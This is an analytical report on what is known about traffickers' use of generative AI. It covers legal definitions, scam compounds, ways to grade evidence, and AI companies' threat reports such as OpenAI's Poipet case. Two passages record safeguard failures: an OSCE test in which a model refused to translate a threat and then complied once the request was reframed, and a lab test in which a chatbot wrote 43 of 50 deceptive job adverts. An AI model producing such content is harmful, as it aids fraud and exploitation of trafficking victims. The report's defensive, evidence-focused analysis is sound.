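# What Is Known About Human Traffickers' Use of Generative AI

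## What counts as a trafficker using generative AI

Human trafficking is the recruitment, movement or holding of people in order to exploit them, usually by force or deception. Generative AI is software, such as chatbots and image generators, that produces new text, images, audio, video or code. Governments, UN bodies and charities now regularly warn that traffickers use it, but few of these warnings include a case that a reader could look up. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) published its latest global report on trafficking on 30 November 2026. An agency story about the report in The Straits Times, *Traffickers increasingly target girls online, UN report finds* (2026), listed AI and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) alongside social media, dating apps, online games and encrypted messaging.

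Such a warning is true only if someone has used generative AI in the course of trafficking. This excludes many crimes that involve AI but are not trafficking, as well as much of the technology that traffickers rely on, which is not generative AI.

### The legal definition

The standard definition comes from Article 3 of the United Nations' *Protocol to Prevent, Suppress and Punish Trafficking in Persons* (2000). It has three elements:

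- an act: recruiting, transporting, transferring, harbouring or receiving a person;
- a means: force or the threat of it, other coercion, abduction, fraud, deception, abuse of power or of a position of vulnerability, or payment to someone who controls the person;
- a purpose: exploitation, which includes at least sexual exploitation, forced labour, slavery and similar practices, servitude and the removal of organs.

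According to UNODC's teaching material, one act and one means are enough for the offence when combined with the purpose of exploitation. Once a prosecutor has shown one of the means, the victim's consent is no defence. If the victim is under 18, the prosecutor does not need to show any means.

In an invented case, a man advertises a hotel job abroad. A 24-year-old woman applies, and he pays for her flight. His partner meets her at the airport, takes her passport and makes her clean rooms without pay until she has "repaid" the fare. This is trafficking because the man recruited and transported her (the act), deceived her about the job (the means), and did so to let his partner exploit her labour (the purpose). If he wrote the advert with a chatbot, he used generative AI for both the act and the means, so he counts as a trafficker using generative AI.

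Small changes to the facts alter the answer. If the hotel pays what the advert promised and she is free to leave, nobody has trafficked her, whatever software produced the advert. If she is 17, the prosecutor no longer has to prove that the advert misled her, though the chatbot was still used to recruit her. If the police arrest the man before she flies, he may still have committed an offence, because the definition requires a purpose of exploitation even if no exploitation has happened yet. Article 5 also requires states to criminalise attempts where their legal systems allow.

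Outsiders can rarely see the element of purpose. In *Trafficking into Cyber Scam Operations* (2026), the 57-state Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) graded 82 online job adverts by their combinations of warning signs, but cautioned that such grading cannot confirm trafficking in any individual case. Signs that a chatbot wrote a suspicious advert are not further evidence of trafficking.

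The protocol's list of forms of exploitation does not mention forced criminality, in which trafficking victims are made to commit crimes such as fraud or drug dealing. But the list is open-ended, and *A Wicked Problem* (2026), by the UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR), counts people as trafficked if criminals deceived, coerced or threatened them into running scams. The OSCE found that many of its states have no separate legal category for forced criminality and record such cases as forced labour, so searching court records for "forced criminality" will miss some of them. UN member states reached a shared understanding of the crime only in June 2026, according to *Forced into Crime* (2026), a statement by ICAT, the UN-led coordination group on trafficking. They agreed that people compelled to offend as a direct consequence of being trafficked are victims.

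### Neighbouring crimes

Migrant smuggling is the crime most similar to trafficking. UNODC's *Comparing smuggling of migrants and trafficking in persons* (2019) gives its legal definition as procuring a person's illegal entry into a state for financial or other material gain. Smuggling always crosses a border, while trafficking can take place within one town. A smuggler sells a service, usually to a willing customer, and their dealings usually end after the crossing, whereas a trafficker profits from exploiting the person. ICAT (2016) describes smuggling as a crime against the state and trafficking as a crime against individuals.

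Smuggling can turn into trafficking partway through. In a training example from UNODC, a gang agrees to smuggle ten people for $10,000 each. Nine pay on arrival and go free. The gang raises the tenth person's fee to $30,000, and when she cannot pay, it sells her to a brothel owner. The gang has smuggled nine people and trafficked one. If it had forged all ten visas with an image generator, the forgeries would be evidence of AI use in smuggling. That would include the trafficked woman's visa, unless the gang already meant to sell her when it forged the visa.

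Online fraud deceives people into handing over money, without anyone recruiting, moving or holding them. It can become part of trafficking in two ways. First, traffickers may use a false job offer to recruit a victim. The same advert is only fraud if the recruiter takes an "application fee" and disappears, but it is trafficking if he delivers the applicant to someone who will exploit her. Second, traffickers may force their victims to commit fraud, as happens in scam compounds.

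Sextortion is blackmail with sexual images, real or fabricated. Press accounts often count it as trafficking. ITWeb's *Tech gives traffickers a devastating new weapon* opens with trafficked women and children "lured into financial extortion and sextortion", but later describes financial sextortion as a crime whose perpetrators want only money. Such a blackmailer coerces his victim, but he has not recruited or harboured anyone for exploitation. Sextortion becomes part of trafficking when the threat is used to recruit or hold a person, for instance to force her into prostitution. It is less clear whether a blackmailer who never meets his victim but makes her perform sexual acts on camera is a trafficker. He exploits her, but the protocol does not define recruitment, and whether he recruited her depends on national law.

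The use of AI to make child abuse images raises the same problem. In CBN News' *With Traffickers Using AI to Target Kids, Anti-Traffickers Use New AI Tools*, a campaigner illustrates traffickers' use of AI with synthetic abuse images, chatbots that help adults write like children, and blackmail with fake nudes. All are serious, but none is trafficking by itself. An offender who turns a child's holiday photograph into an abuse image harms that child, but may never have contacted them. The images become part of a trafficking case if someone recruits or harbours a child to produce them, or uses them to force a child into exploitation. The definition of trafficking is easier to meet for a child than for an adult because no means need be shown, but it still requires both the act and the purpose.

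### What generative AI is, and what it is not

A generative model learns patterns from a large body of text, pictures or recordings and produces new material in response to a request. A language model does this with words, and a chatbot is a language model that a person can converse with. Other models make pictures or video, or clone a voice. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task of several steps with little supervision. Many models run on their makers' computers, so those makers hold records of each account. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where its maker cannot see how it is used.

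A recruiter can use social media and encrypted messaging without using generative AI, because these services can transmit messages without generating them. Survivors told OHCHR that recruiters had posted jobs in ordinary employment groups on Facebook and other platforms. Recruiters then typically moved the conversation to apps such as Telegram or WhatsApp.

Machine translation is harder to separate from generative AI. Translation websites and phone apps were in common use long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they convert text that somebody has already written. A chatbot can also compose the text, using local idiom or the jargon of a trade. In *New Frontiers* (2024), the OSCE and the Regional Support Office of the Bali Process, an Asia-Pacific forum on smuggling and trafficking, judged that language models often outperformed the usual online translators, especially in less common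 languages. But the two look much alike from the outside. The OSCE names a program that scam compounds use to run many social media accounts and translate messages automatically, but does not identify what kind of translation engine it uses. A survivor who remembers that the computer translated everything may or may not have used a chatbot.

Face-swap software uses AI to map one person's face onto another's in a photograph or live video. It is an older and narrower tool than a chatbot or a general image generator. The OSCE and the Bali Process Regional Support Office define "deepfake" to include both altered recordings and wholly synthetic ones. A report of deepfakes on video calls may therefore refer only to face-swapping, and it should not count as evidence that anyone used a language model.

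### How a scam compound works

Much of the argument about traffickers and AI concerns scam compounds, guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked, carry out online fraud. According to the OSCE, the first large ones appeared in Southeast Asia between 2015 and 2018. Recruitment begins with what looks like an ordinary job offer. Amy Pope, who heads the UN's migration agency, told UN News (2026) that recruiters look for people who speak English well and often hold degrees. A recruiter makes contact on a private messaging app, then arranges the visa, flight and housing, which makes the offer more believable. When the worker arrives, the operators take their passport and often their phone, and the worker begins to accumulate debts.

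Two survivors who advised the OSCE described a strict hierarchy. Owners with connections to local security forces and politicians sit at the top, followed by operations managers and supervisors, then team leaders who each run 10 to 15 workers. The working day lasts 12 to 18 hours. A worker may owe $5,000 to $30,000 as a "purchase price", and compounds sell workers to one another for similar sums. Operators enforce targets with beatings, electric shocks and confinement in dark rooms. One Bangladeshi survivor told OHCHR that he had to sign an 18-month contract to make $200,000 in profit for the company.

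The work is fraud. In a romance or investment scam, the worker befriends a stranger online, sometimes over months, and steers them towards a fake investment platform. The stranger often pays through a genuine cryptocurrency exchange first, and the money then moves to wallets the criminals control.

A scam compound therefore has two sets of victims. The OSCE calls the people who lose their savings "financial victims" to distinguish them from the trafficking victims who write to them. Press stories about AI in scam compounds often cover only how it helps deceive the financial victims, through more fluent messages or more convincing faces. This use of AI is connected to trafficking only if someone used one of the means in the protocol to recruit or hold the worker who sends the messages.

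Not everyone working in a scam compound is a trafficking victim. Compounds also employ managers and staff from criminal networks, and some workers arrive knowing that the job is fraud. But OHCHR found that most of those who expected to do illicit work did not expect detention and severe violence. They can still be trafficking victims if the operators deceived them about the conditions or later refused to let them leave. The OSCE describes a 2021 raid on call centres in North Macedonia in which police classed 7 of 48 people from Taiwan as organisers and the other 41 as potential victims.

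### Who is using the software

If investigators find a chatbot account that was used inside a compound, the user may be a trafficker who writes job adverts, threatens workers or hides money. The user may equally be a trafficked worker whom the operators force to use AI to write to fraud targets. The account log would look like a criminal's even though the user was a victim. In that case the traffickers are still using AI, through the worker, and Article 5 of the protocol also covers people who organise or direct others to commit trafficking.

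Some people are both victims of trafficking and recruiters for traffickers. A survivor told OHCHR that he could leave only if he recruited two people to take his place. If he had used a chatbot to write the recruitment messages, he would have been recruiting for traffickers while he was still their victim. The principle of non-punishment is meant for situations like his. It protects trafficked people from prosecution for crimes they commit as a direct consequence of being trafficked.

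A third kind of user sells software. The OSCE and the Bali Process Regional Support Office expected traffickers to use consumer AI unmodified and to buy anything more elaborate from criminal suppliers, much as they already buy racks of phones that run many accounts at once. A supplier might build a language model into a program for managing scam conversations and sell it to both compounds and ordinary fraudsters. Under Article 5, states must also punish accomplices, but the offence requires intent, so a seller who knows that the buyer holds workers captive is in a very different position from one who knows only that the buyer commits fraud. Finding such a product proves that it was on sale, but is weak evidence of which customers used it or whether they were traffickers.

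### The stages at which AI could be used

The examples below are possibilities, not findings. Most follow scenarios in *New Frontiers*.

| Stage | What happens | What generative AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | A recruiter finds a person and makes an offer | Write a job advert in a language the recruiter does not speak |
| Transport | Someone moves the person to the place of exploitation | Produce a false visa or employer's letter |
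| Control | The trafficker stops the person from leaving | Fabricate a sexual image, which the trafficker threatens to send to the family |
| Exploitation | The trafficker profits from the person's labour or body | Draft the romance-scam messages that a captive worker has to send |
| Handling money | The trafficker hides the proceeds | Produce a false identity document for opening a bank account |

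The OSCE and the Bali Process Regional Support Office predicted that deceptive and coercive online recruitment would be traffickers' most common use of generative AI. They acknowledged in 2024 that there had been very little research into what traffickers actually do with the technology.

Evidence that traffickers use AI at one stage does not show that they use it at another. A compound whose workers use a chatbot to write to fraud targets is using AI in the exploitation stage, but its recruiters may still find new workers through friends and relatives, using only a phone. Money laundering is less directly connected to trafficking because it is not among the acts listed in Article 3. A false identity document used to open a bank account belongs to a trafficking case only if investigators can trace the money back to someone's exploitation.

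## How to grade a claimed case

Anyone who claims that a trafficker used generative AI is asserting that someone used generative AI and that the conduct was trafficking, and often also that the AI changed the outcome. Each assertion needs its own evidence. In the invented hotel case, the man's chat history would show that a chatbot wrote the job advert, but not that his partner took the woman's passport. The woman could describe how her passport was taken, but she probably wouldn't know what wrote the advert.

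A claimed case has two links to grade. The AI link is the evidence that someone used generative AI, and the trafficking link is the evidence that the conduct was trafficking as the UN protocol defines it. Each link gets one of four grades, depending on where the evidence came from. Judging whether the AI made a difference is harder and needs a different test.

### The four grades

A direct trace is a record left by the use itself, such as account logs, a seized phone, leaked files or software code. It is the best evidence that AI was used, because nobody has to remember or guess which program they saw. Traffickers can also leave direct traces of trafficking, such as a ledger of workers' debts and resale prices. Mistakes are usually about who used the software and why. Several people may share an account, or a criminal may have bought it from someone else. A request for a hotel advert looks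 the same whether a hotel or a trafficker sends it. If a company publishes only a summary of its logs, outsiders have to trust its reading of them.

First-hand testimony is an account by someone who saw or took part in the conduct. It is often strong evidence for the trafficking link, since a worker knows whether a guard hit him and whether he could leave. Its value for the AI link depends on how directly he dealt with the software. Someone who typed instructions into a chatbot knows more than someone who only noticed that the managers' English had improved. Witnesses also mix up what they saw with what other workers told them. An interviewer who asks "did they use AI?" may get a yes that an open question would not have produced.

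An institutional statement is an assertion by an agency or charity that names no case a reader could check. It can be well founded, since the staff who wrote it may have read hundreds of confidential files. But it may also rest on newspaper stories, another agency's statement or a loose definition of trafficking, and the reader cannot tell which.

A projection is a claim about what traffickers could or will do, including claims based on tests of what a model can produce. Projections can give early warning, and other researchers can often repeat the test behind them. The typical error is to assume that traffickers already do what a model makes possible. Even if a chatbot can write a persuasive advert in Amharic, traffickers may not be using it.

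The grades run roughly from strongest to weakest, though a careful survivor interview is stronger evidence than a log of doubtful origin. A claim that traffickers used AI needs evidence of both the trafficking and the AI use, and it is only as strong as the weaker of the two. If there is a direct trace of the AI use but only an institutional statement about the trafficking, the whole claim is graded as an institutional statement.

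Cases are often lopsided in this way because different people see the two kinds of conduct. An AI company sees the requests but not the locked dormitory, and a survivor who was held there may never have seen the account. Police who raid a compound could get evidence of both if they free the workers and seize the computers on the same day. Otherwise somebody has to connect the two, for example by matching the phone number on an AI account to the number a recruiter used to message a survivor.

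### Whether the AI made a difference

An investigator can establish what happened from logs and witnesses, but to decide whether the AI mattered, they also have to estimate what would have happened without it. A recruiter who wrote his advert with a chatbot might otherwise have paid a translator or copied an old advert, and the same woman might have applied.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees the American intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to set out plausible rival explanations when a major judgement is uncertain, a rule that also suits claims that AI helped traffickers. Suppose a gang that has only ever recruited Hindi speakers opens a chatbot account, and a month later it is recruiting in Nepali. The chatbot may have let it reach people it could not reach before. Or the gang may have hired a Nepali speaker who used the chatbot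 only to save time typing. An investigator who can rule out such a hire has some evidence that the chatbot contributed to the change.

In most single cases, whether the trafficker gained anything from using AI will be "unknown". This does not weaken the evidence of use, because a trafficker can use a chatbot without gaining anything from it.

### Established ways of grading evidence

Intelligence officers have long graded the source and the information separately, using the Admiralty system. In a standard version, found in a draft of NATO doctrine on intelligence procedures, the analyst rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) and the information from 1 (completely credible) to 5 (improbable). F means that the analyst cannot judge the source, and 6 means the same for the information. A probably true report from a usually reliable source is therefore B2. The analyst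 must choose the letter and the number independently, so that a source's good reputation does not improve the rating of an implausible report, and should also consider whether the source had access to the information.

The four grades describe where evidence came from. The Admiralty system adds a check on whether the source is usually right, and is most useful for institutional statements. If a respected police force announces that a gang "used AI" but gives no details, the statement might rate B6, meaning that the source is usually reliable but an outsider cannot judge whether the claim is true.

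British police use a related scheme, which the College of Policing's *Intelligence report* explains. Officers call a source reliable only if the source is competent and has generally given reliable information before. Someone who has never given them information is "untested", which is not a criticism. Most trafficking survivors would start there. A separate letter records how the source came to know:

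- A: the source knows it directly, for example from witnessing it;
- B: the source knows it indirectly, but separate first-hand information corroborates it;
- C: someone else told the source;
- D: there is no means of assessing it;
- E: the officer suspects that it is false.

A worker who pasted a chatbot's replies into conversations gets an A for his account of doing so. If he also says the bosses used AI to write the job adverts, but only heard this from a roommate, that claim gets a C.

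The fullest guide to verifying material found online is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), by the UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley. It divides verification into checks on the source, the file and the content. Suppose an anonymous Telegram user posts a screenshot of a chatbot, said to be from inside a scam compound. An investigator would check whether the user's other posts suggest that he was there, whether anyone has altered the image, and whether the visible details fit what is known of the building. She would also look for earlier copies. OHCHR advises investigators to describe the earliest one only as the "first copy found online", because the image may have circulated privately before anyone posted it.

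Under the protocol, investigators who find an item should also save the web address, the page's source code and an image of the full page, and compute a hash value, a short string of characters that lets others confirm that nobody has changed the file since. They should keep a chain of custody, a dated record of everyone who has held the item. Their report should set out the methods, the underlying data and any gaps, unless there is a good reason for secrecy. These records let other people check a direct trace.

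None of these methods establishes whether the conduct was trafficking. An A1 report that a gang used a chatbot to write romance-scam messages is excellent evidence of fraud, but it doesn't show whether trafficking was involved.

### What "likely" and "increasingly" commit a writer to

Readers can badly misjudge a hedge, as an example retold by Collins in *Words of estimative probability* shows. In March 1951, a CIA office warned that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took this to mean a chance of about 65%. When he asked members of the board responsible for such estimates, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

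Intelligence agencies now attach numbers to words such as "likely", which means roughly 55–75% in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), 55–80% under the American standards and 60–90% in the NATO draft. They also keep probability separate from confidence, which is a judgement about how sound the evidence is. For example, it is very probable that some trafficker somewhere has used a chatbot, because chatbots are cheap and popular, but that reasonable inference can be made without anyone having seen a case. ODNI does not let analysts state a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. The National Intelligence University found that agencies used confidence levels inconsistently because an earlier version of the American rules never defined them.

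Public warnings about trafficking seldom come with a scale. A reader can still ask what each word commits the writer to.

| Wording | What it asserts | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "may", "might", "could" | The thing is possible; there may be no cases at all | A test or a plausible scenario |
| "is likely to" | A forecast | Reasons, and ideally a stated probability |
| "likely used" | An inference about a past event | The facts behind the inference |
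| "increasingly" | A rise over time | Comparable counts from at least two dates |
| "already", "are using" | At least one real case | The case |

The word "might" deserves particular suspicion. The UK government tells its analysts to avoid sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a judgement without making clear what it is. "Increasingly" can also mislead, because it sounds like a measurement. The OSCE and the Bali Process Regional Support Office wrote in 2024 that AI was "increasingly becoming a tool" for recruiting people into scam centres, but gave no count or source for the rise. On the same page they said that only some scammers in the centres used AI, in some contexts, which is the safer claim to quote.

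Writers also tend to drop hedges when they quote one another. In its *Intelligence management authorised professional practice* (2025), the College of Policing warns that readers may misrepresent a vague assessment, by accident or on purpose, especially when they quote it in another document. For example, removing "may" from "Traffickers may use voice cloning" turns a possibility into a report of actual cases.

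### Whether two sources are independent

A second source strengthens a claim only if it did not get its information from the first. NATO warns that several offices may pass on a single-source report until it seems to come from all of them, a problem it calls circular reporting. The College of Policing accepts corroboration only if it is independent and "not from the same original source".

Suppose a charity's newsletter mentions that recruiters have cloned a relative's voice. A newspaper quotes the newsletter, a ministry cites the newspaper, and the charity's next annual report cites the ministry as official confirmation. The claim now appears in four documents, but the only evidence for it is what the charity had at the start. A number can also change meaning as it is repeated, as some of the figures in circulation have.

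A grader can test independence by tracing each statement through its footnotes and attributions to a record or a witness. Statements that trace back to the same interview count as one source, and a statement that can't be traced to any origin cannot corroborate anything. Where there are no footnotes, the grader can look for shared oddities, such as the same example, mistake or unusual phrase. It also helps to ask whether the later writer would have made the statement without the earlier document.

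Some sources are more independent of each other than others. If two charities interview the same survivor, a reader can check whether her story is consistent, but not whether she was mistaken about the software. Accounts from two survivors of the same compound are better evidence, unless the survivors have discussed their experiences in a shelter. An AI company and a survivor who identify the same compound without knowing of each other would corroborate each other well, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake.

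Checking a footnote can also lower the grade of a link. In their brief on trafficking, the OSCE and the Bali Process Regional Support Office wrote that people were "already" using generative AI to copy and paste translations to deceive. Their endnote cites a 2024 CBS News story, *How AI is revolutionizing Internet fraud and romance scams*. Some romance scammers are trafficked workers, so the story may have some bearing on trafficking. But its title mentions only fraud and scams, so a reader would have to check the story itself for evidence about traffickers. The brief repeats the claim word for word four pages later, without the endnote.

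### Four invented claims, graded

A police force announces that it has broken up a trafficking gang that "used AI to lure young women", but gives no names, charges or court. The trafficking link and the AI link are both institutional statements. The force presumably has evidence of trafficking, but "AI" could mean a chatbot, a translation app or a filter on a profile photograph. If a prosecutor later produces the gang's chatbot history in court, the AI link becomes a direct trace. The victims' evidence in that case could raise the trafficking link to first-hand testimony. The word "lure" suggests that the AI made a difference, but nothing in the announcement supports that.

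A survivor tells a charity in an interview that a recruiter promised him an office job and that guards then held him in a scam compound for eight months. His team leader made him paste replies from "the AI" into his chats. His first-hand testimony is strong evidence of trafficking because he describes both the deception and the captivity. His account of the AI is also first-hand, but the interviewer should ask what he typed and what came back. If he gave the program an instruction and it composed a new message, it was probably a chatbot. If he typed a message in Chinese and it came back in English, he may have been using a translator. He may also know that he could handle more conversations with the software than without it. That would be evidence that AI changed his work, but not that it affected how he or anyone else was recruited.

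An AI company says it has banned an account that produced job adverts in three languages for "customer service" posts in a border town known for scam compounds. The AI link is a direct trace, though readers see only the company's summary of it. The company infers the trafficking from the location and the wording and has not identified anyone who answered an advert, so the trafficking link is only an institutional statement. That link would be much stronger if the user had also asked the chatbot to keep a table of workers' debts and confiscated passports. Nobody can tell from the logs whether the adverts brought in anyone whom older methods would have missed.

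The last claim comes from a laboratory test. Researchers ask a chatbot for 50 deceptive job adverts, it writes 43, and a newspaper reports that AI "is helping traffickers recruit". Although the researchers have a complete record of what the model produced, the AI link is a projection rather than a direct trace of traffickers' use, because the users were researchers. The trafficking link is also a projection, since nobody recruited anyone. The test cannot show whether AI made a difference, because there was no real outcome to change.

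In August 2024, the OSCE and the Bali Process Regional Support Office tested a small open-weight model by asking it to translate a threat aimed at a potential victim. The model refused, but translated the threat when they changed the context so that the request seemed harmless. They showed that a user could get around that model's safeguards, but not that any trafficker had tried.

### Acting before cases are confirmed

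The main objection to this kind of grading is that it could delay prevention. The OSCE and the Bali Process Regional Support Office called for action "before the most severe impacts of AI-enabled trafficking are realised". They pointed out that traffickers had adopted websites, social media and new financial technology as each appeared, and argued that recruitment conversations are hard to find because they look so much like innocent ones. If so, a shortage of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that traffickers are not using AI, and a government that waits for a court judgment may start training its staff years too late.

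This is a good argument against waiting, but it does not justify presenting a projection as a finding. Intelligence services face the same problem and label the material they pass on. NATO allows staff to pass on urgent, unprocessed material with suitable caveats. The UK government's *PHIA common analytical standards* tell analysts to distinguish judgements that rely on available information from those that rely only on assumptions. When the answer is unclear but someone must act, the College of Policing suggests having analysts argue for competing views before the decision-maker chooses on the best assessment available. A ministry could likewise announce that it knows of no confirmed case but is training hotline staff because current models can write convincing adverts in dozens of languages.

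How much a projection can justify depends on the consequences of being wrong. Asking hotline staff to record suspected AI use, as the OSCE and the Bali Process Regional Support Office recommended, takes little effort and produces better evidence for the next decision. A laboratory test is not enough to justify blocking every job advert that looks machine-written, because that would hurt honest employers and the migrants who want to work for them.

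Campaigners who honestly label a claim as a projection may lose funding, since a funder with a limited budget may prefer a confirmed threat to a possible one. But a funder who mistakes a projection for a finding may pay for software to detect deepfake recruiters in a region where most victims already know their recruiter.

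## What AI companies have found in their account records

Most chatbots run on their makers' computers, so the makers' records are an obvious place to look for direct traces of traffickers using generative AI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish threat reports in which they describe misuse they found and stopped. Most of the people in these reports are hackers, propagandists or fraudsters. But in July 2026 OpenAI described a scam network near the Cambodian city of Poipet whose accounts also contained strong signs of trafficking.

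### How a threat report comes about

Investigations often begin with a tip. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to a fake-job operation in Cambodia, described in *Task scam* (2025). An independent researcher alerted Anthropic to a Telegram bot for romance scammers, described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). Anthropic found other cases through its own analysts' searches or with Clio, a tool that analyses conversations in bulk while protecting users' privacy. OpenAI came across the scam in *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) by chance, when the scammers texted what looked like a random set of British phone numbers and one of them belonged to an OpenAI investigator.

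Investigators then review the accounts' activity, because a single request seldom shows whether a user is abusing the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that may be innocent or abusive depending on the context. The company therefore looks for patterns of behaviour. In a Cambodian romance scam described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), for example, users translated chats between Chinese and Japanese, asked for replies in the voice of a flirty young woman, and gave the model a biography in which she dabbled in online investment. Investigators also found some of the generated comments on Facebook and X, under photographs copied from a real influencer.

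The next step is attribution, which means judging who the users are and where they work. The evidence includes the language of their prompts, when they are active and any overlap with material elsewhere online. OpenAI usually describes its conclusions as "likely" or "very likely", without percentages. It bans the accounts and shares details with other companies and the authorities, who may learn more from their own records. After OpenAI shared what it knew about the romance scam, Meta traced related activity to a "newly stood up scam compound in Cambodia".

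Companies publish only some of what they find. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes only a tiny fraction of that number. Anthropic cautions that these cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. The report would therefore probably leave out a recruiter who used Claude to translate a few job adverts.

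A threat report may cover only one topic, so the absence of trafficking from it is weak evidence that the company found none. OpenAI's threat report for June 2026, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers only Chinese propaganda. OpenAI described the Poipet network, which it also disrupted in 2026, in a separate post at the end of July.

### The Poipet network

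OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes a coordinated network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia. The users were probably working in or around Poipet, a city on the Thai border that journalists and researchers have repeatedly linked to scam compounds and trafficking. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI does not disclose how many accounts there were or when they were active.

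OpenAI mostly describes fraud. The users posed as romantic partners, investment experts, police officers and gambling website staff, and often combined several of these roles in one scheme. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to targets on WhatsApp and Telegram. Judging by those messages, the network may have been in contact with hundreds of targets and taken thousands of dollars from some of them, but OpenAI could not verify the losses.

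The users also generated images of forged documents, including passports. OpenAI lists the passports with fake legal notices and share-purchase confirmations, as documents that supported the scammers' false identities. They are therefore evidence of fraud rather than of the network moving workers across borders on false papers.

OpenAI describes several signs of trafficking, including recruitment. Some users made social media adverts for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, accommodation, meals, visas and work permits. OpenAI reproduced a few of these images, partly redacted. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Poipet Scam Network Using ChatGPT Across Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026) adds that the adverts targeted people in Bangladesh and India and offered a base salary of $800, another $100 for full attendance, and a one-year Cambodian visa.

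Other users kept records of the debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments of people already working there. They also translated discussions about immigration status, work permits, visa overstays and incentives for recruiting others.

The most serious evidence is a set of conversations about apparent detention and attempts to escape. Some also discussed the criminal liability that trafficked people might face for scams they were forced to carry out. OpenAI does not quote these conversations or identify who typed them. They may have come from a manager discussing runaways or from a captive worker asking whether the police would charge him. If a worker wrote them, they are close to first-hand testimony of captivity, though nobody can question him further. It would also mean that OpenAI banned a victim's account along with his captors'.

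OpenAI wrote that the conversations "do not allow us to determine the circumstances of any particular individual". It described the conversations as consistent with public reporting on crime groups in Southeast Asia that trap workers through debt and coercion, and noted that people who conduct scams can be victims themselves.

### How strong the Poipet evidence is

The evidence of AI use is direct, because OpenAI read the logs of its own service. It published samples of the images. Outsiders have to trust its summary of the rest, but there is little reason to doubt that ChatGPT produced the material. The users also did more with it than write to fraud targets. If the workers were trafficked, the network used AI to recruit and exploit them, and to administer the debts that may have held them there.

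The evidence of trafficking is weaker. The adverts show that the network was trying to recruit, and the discussions of visa overstays suggest that it already had foreign staff. Debts and fines alone do not prove coercion, because a harsh employer may lend a worker his airfare and deduct it from his wages without trafficking him. A debt becomes a means of trafficking when the employer uses it to stop the worker from leaving. The talk of detention and escape suggests that this was happening, and it is hard to find an innocent explanation for the records as a whole.

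But OpenAI describes those conversations only briefly, and it has not identified anyone who was held. The debt records are direct traces of how the network treated its staff. The claim that the staff were trafficked is an institutional statement, and OpenAI hedges it, so the whole case gets that grade. It is still much better supported than most institutional statements, because OpenAI describes the records it relied on. The grade could rise if a survivor recognised one of the adverts or police recovered the debt records in a raid.

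OpenAI does not report whether anyone answered the adverts, or whether the network would have struggled to write them without ChatGPT, so it is unknown whether the AI made a difference. In October 2025, the company found that the scam operations it had banned that year mainly used AI to do familiar things faster and on a larger scale.

Some press coverage dropped OpenAI's hedges. The full headline of The Record's *OpenAI* includes "Cambodian scam centers used ChatGPT to lure Indian nationals", and the story opens by stating that the centres integrated the chatbot into "human trafficking operations". OpenAI had written only that some users' content suggested links to trafficking. The Hacker News states that "the threat actors" are known for confiscating passports and forcing people to work in slave-like conditions. This seems to describe such groups in general, since OpenAI does not mention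 confiscated passports in Poipet. All these stories rely on the same post, so they count as one source.

OpenAI probably corrected its post after publishing it, since press reports differ from the current text. On 3 August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026) placed the network in Preah Sihanouk province, which is on the coast, hundreds of kilometres from Poipet. Both Help Net Security and The Hacker News also referred to crime groups in East Asia, whereas OpenAI's post now refers to Southeast Asia. Outsiders cannot check where the accounts actually were.

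### OpenAI's other cases in Cambodia and Myanmar

OpenAI has described several other scam operations that were probably in Cambodia or Myanmar. The most recent before Poipet are two Cambodian cases in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). The table compares what OpenAI reported about the people doing the work.

| Case | Evidence about the workers | Sign of trafficking |
|---|---|---|
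| Romance scam, Cambodia (February 2025) | Meta traced related activity to a new scam compound | Location only |
| Fake-review jobs, Cambodia (February 2025) | None | None; fraud only |
| "Wrong Number", Cambodia (June 2025) | None | None; fraud only |
| Scam centre, Myanmar (October 2025) | Schedules, desk and dormitory lists, questions about criminal penalties | Weak |
| "Date Bait", Cambodia (February 2026) | Translation between supervisors and workers, performance tracking | Weak |
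| "False Witness", Cambodia (February 2026) | None | None; fraud only |
| Poipet, Cambodia (July 2026) | Job adverts, debts and fines, talk of detention and escape | Strong, but no victim identified |

The Myanmar scam centre is the closest to Poipet. Its staff used ChatGPT for their fraud and to run the office. They used it to organise schedules, draft internal announcements, assign desks and beds, and manage the accounts. Some asked it about the penalties for people caught conducting online scams. The case first appeared in OpenAI's October 2025 report. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), a separate web page, repeats it without new evidence.

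The dormitory lists show that at least some of the staff lived on site, which is normal in scam compounds but also in many factories whose migrant workers are free to leave. The questions about penalties suggest that some users knew the work was criminal, but either a captive or a willing employee could have asked them. OpenAI does not report any debts, detention or escape attempts at the centre. The centre may well have held trafficked workers, but the reason to think so comes from what is known about other scam centres in Myanmar.

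Two of the Cambodian cases involve job offers, which makes them easy to mistake for trafficking. In the fake-review scam, users translated messages between Urdu and English. The messages offered pay such as $300 a day for a few hours of remote work. A "recruiter" posted the offer, then a "mentor" trained the applicant to write five-star reviews for luxury brands. "Wrong Number" sent similar offers in six languages, including Swahili and Haitian Creole, and promised more than $5 for one "like" on TikTok.

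The "employees" in both schemes were fraud targets who were not moved or held by anyone. They did tasks online, watched their imaginary earnings grow, and then had to pay a fee before they could withdraw the money. Counting every deceptive job advert in threat reports as trafficking would wrongly include these two cases. The people sending the messages may have been trafficked, but OpenAI reports nothing about their conditions.

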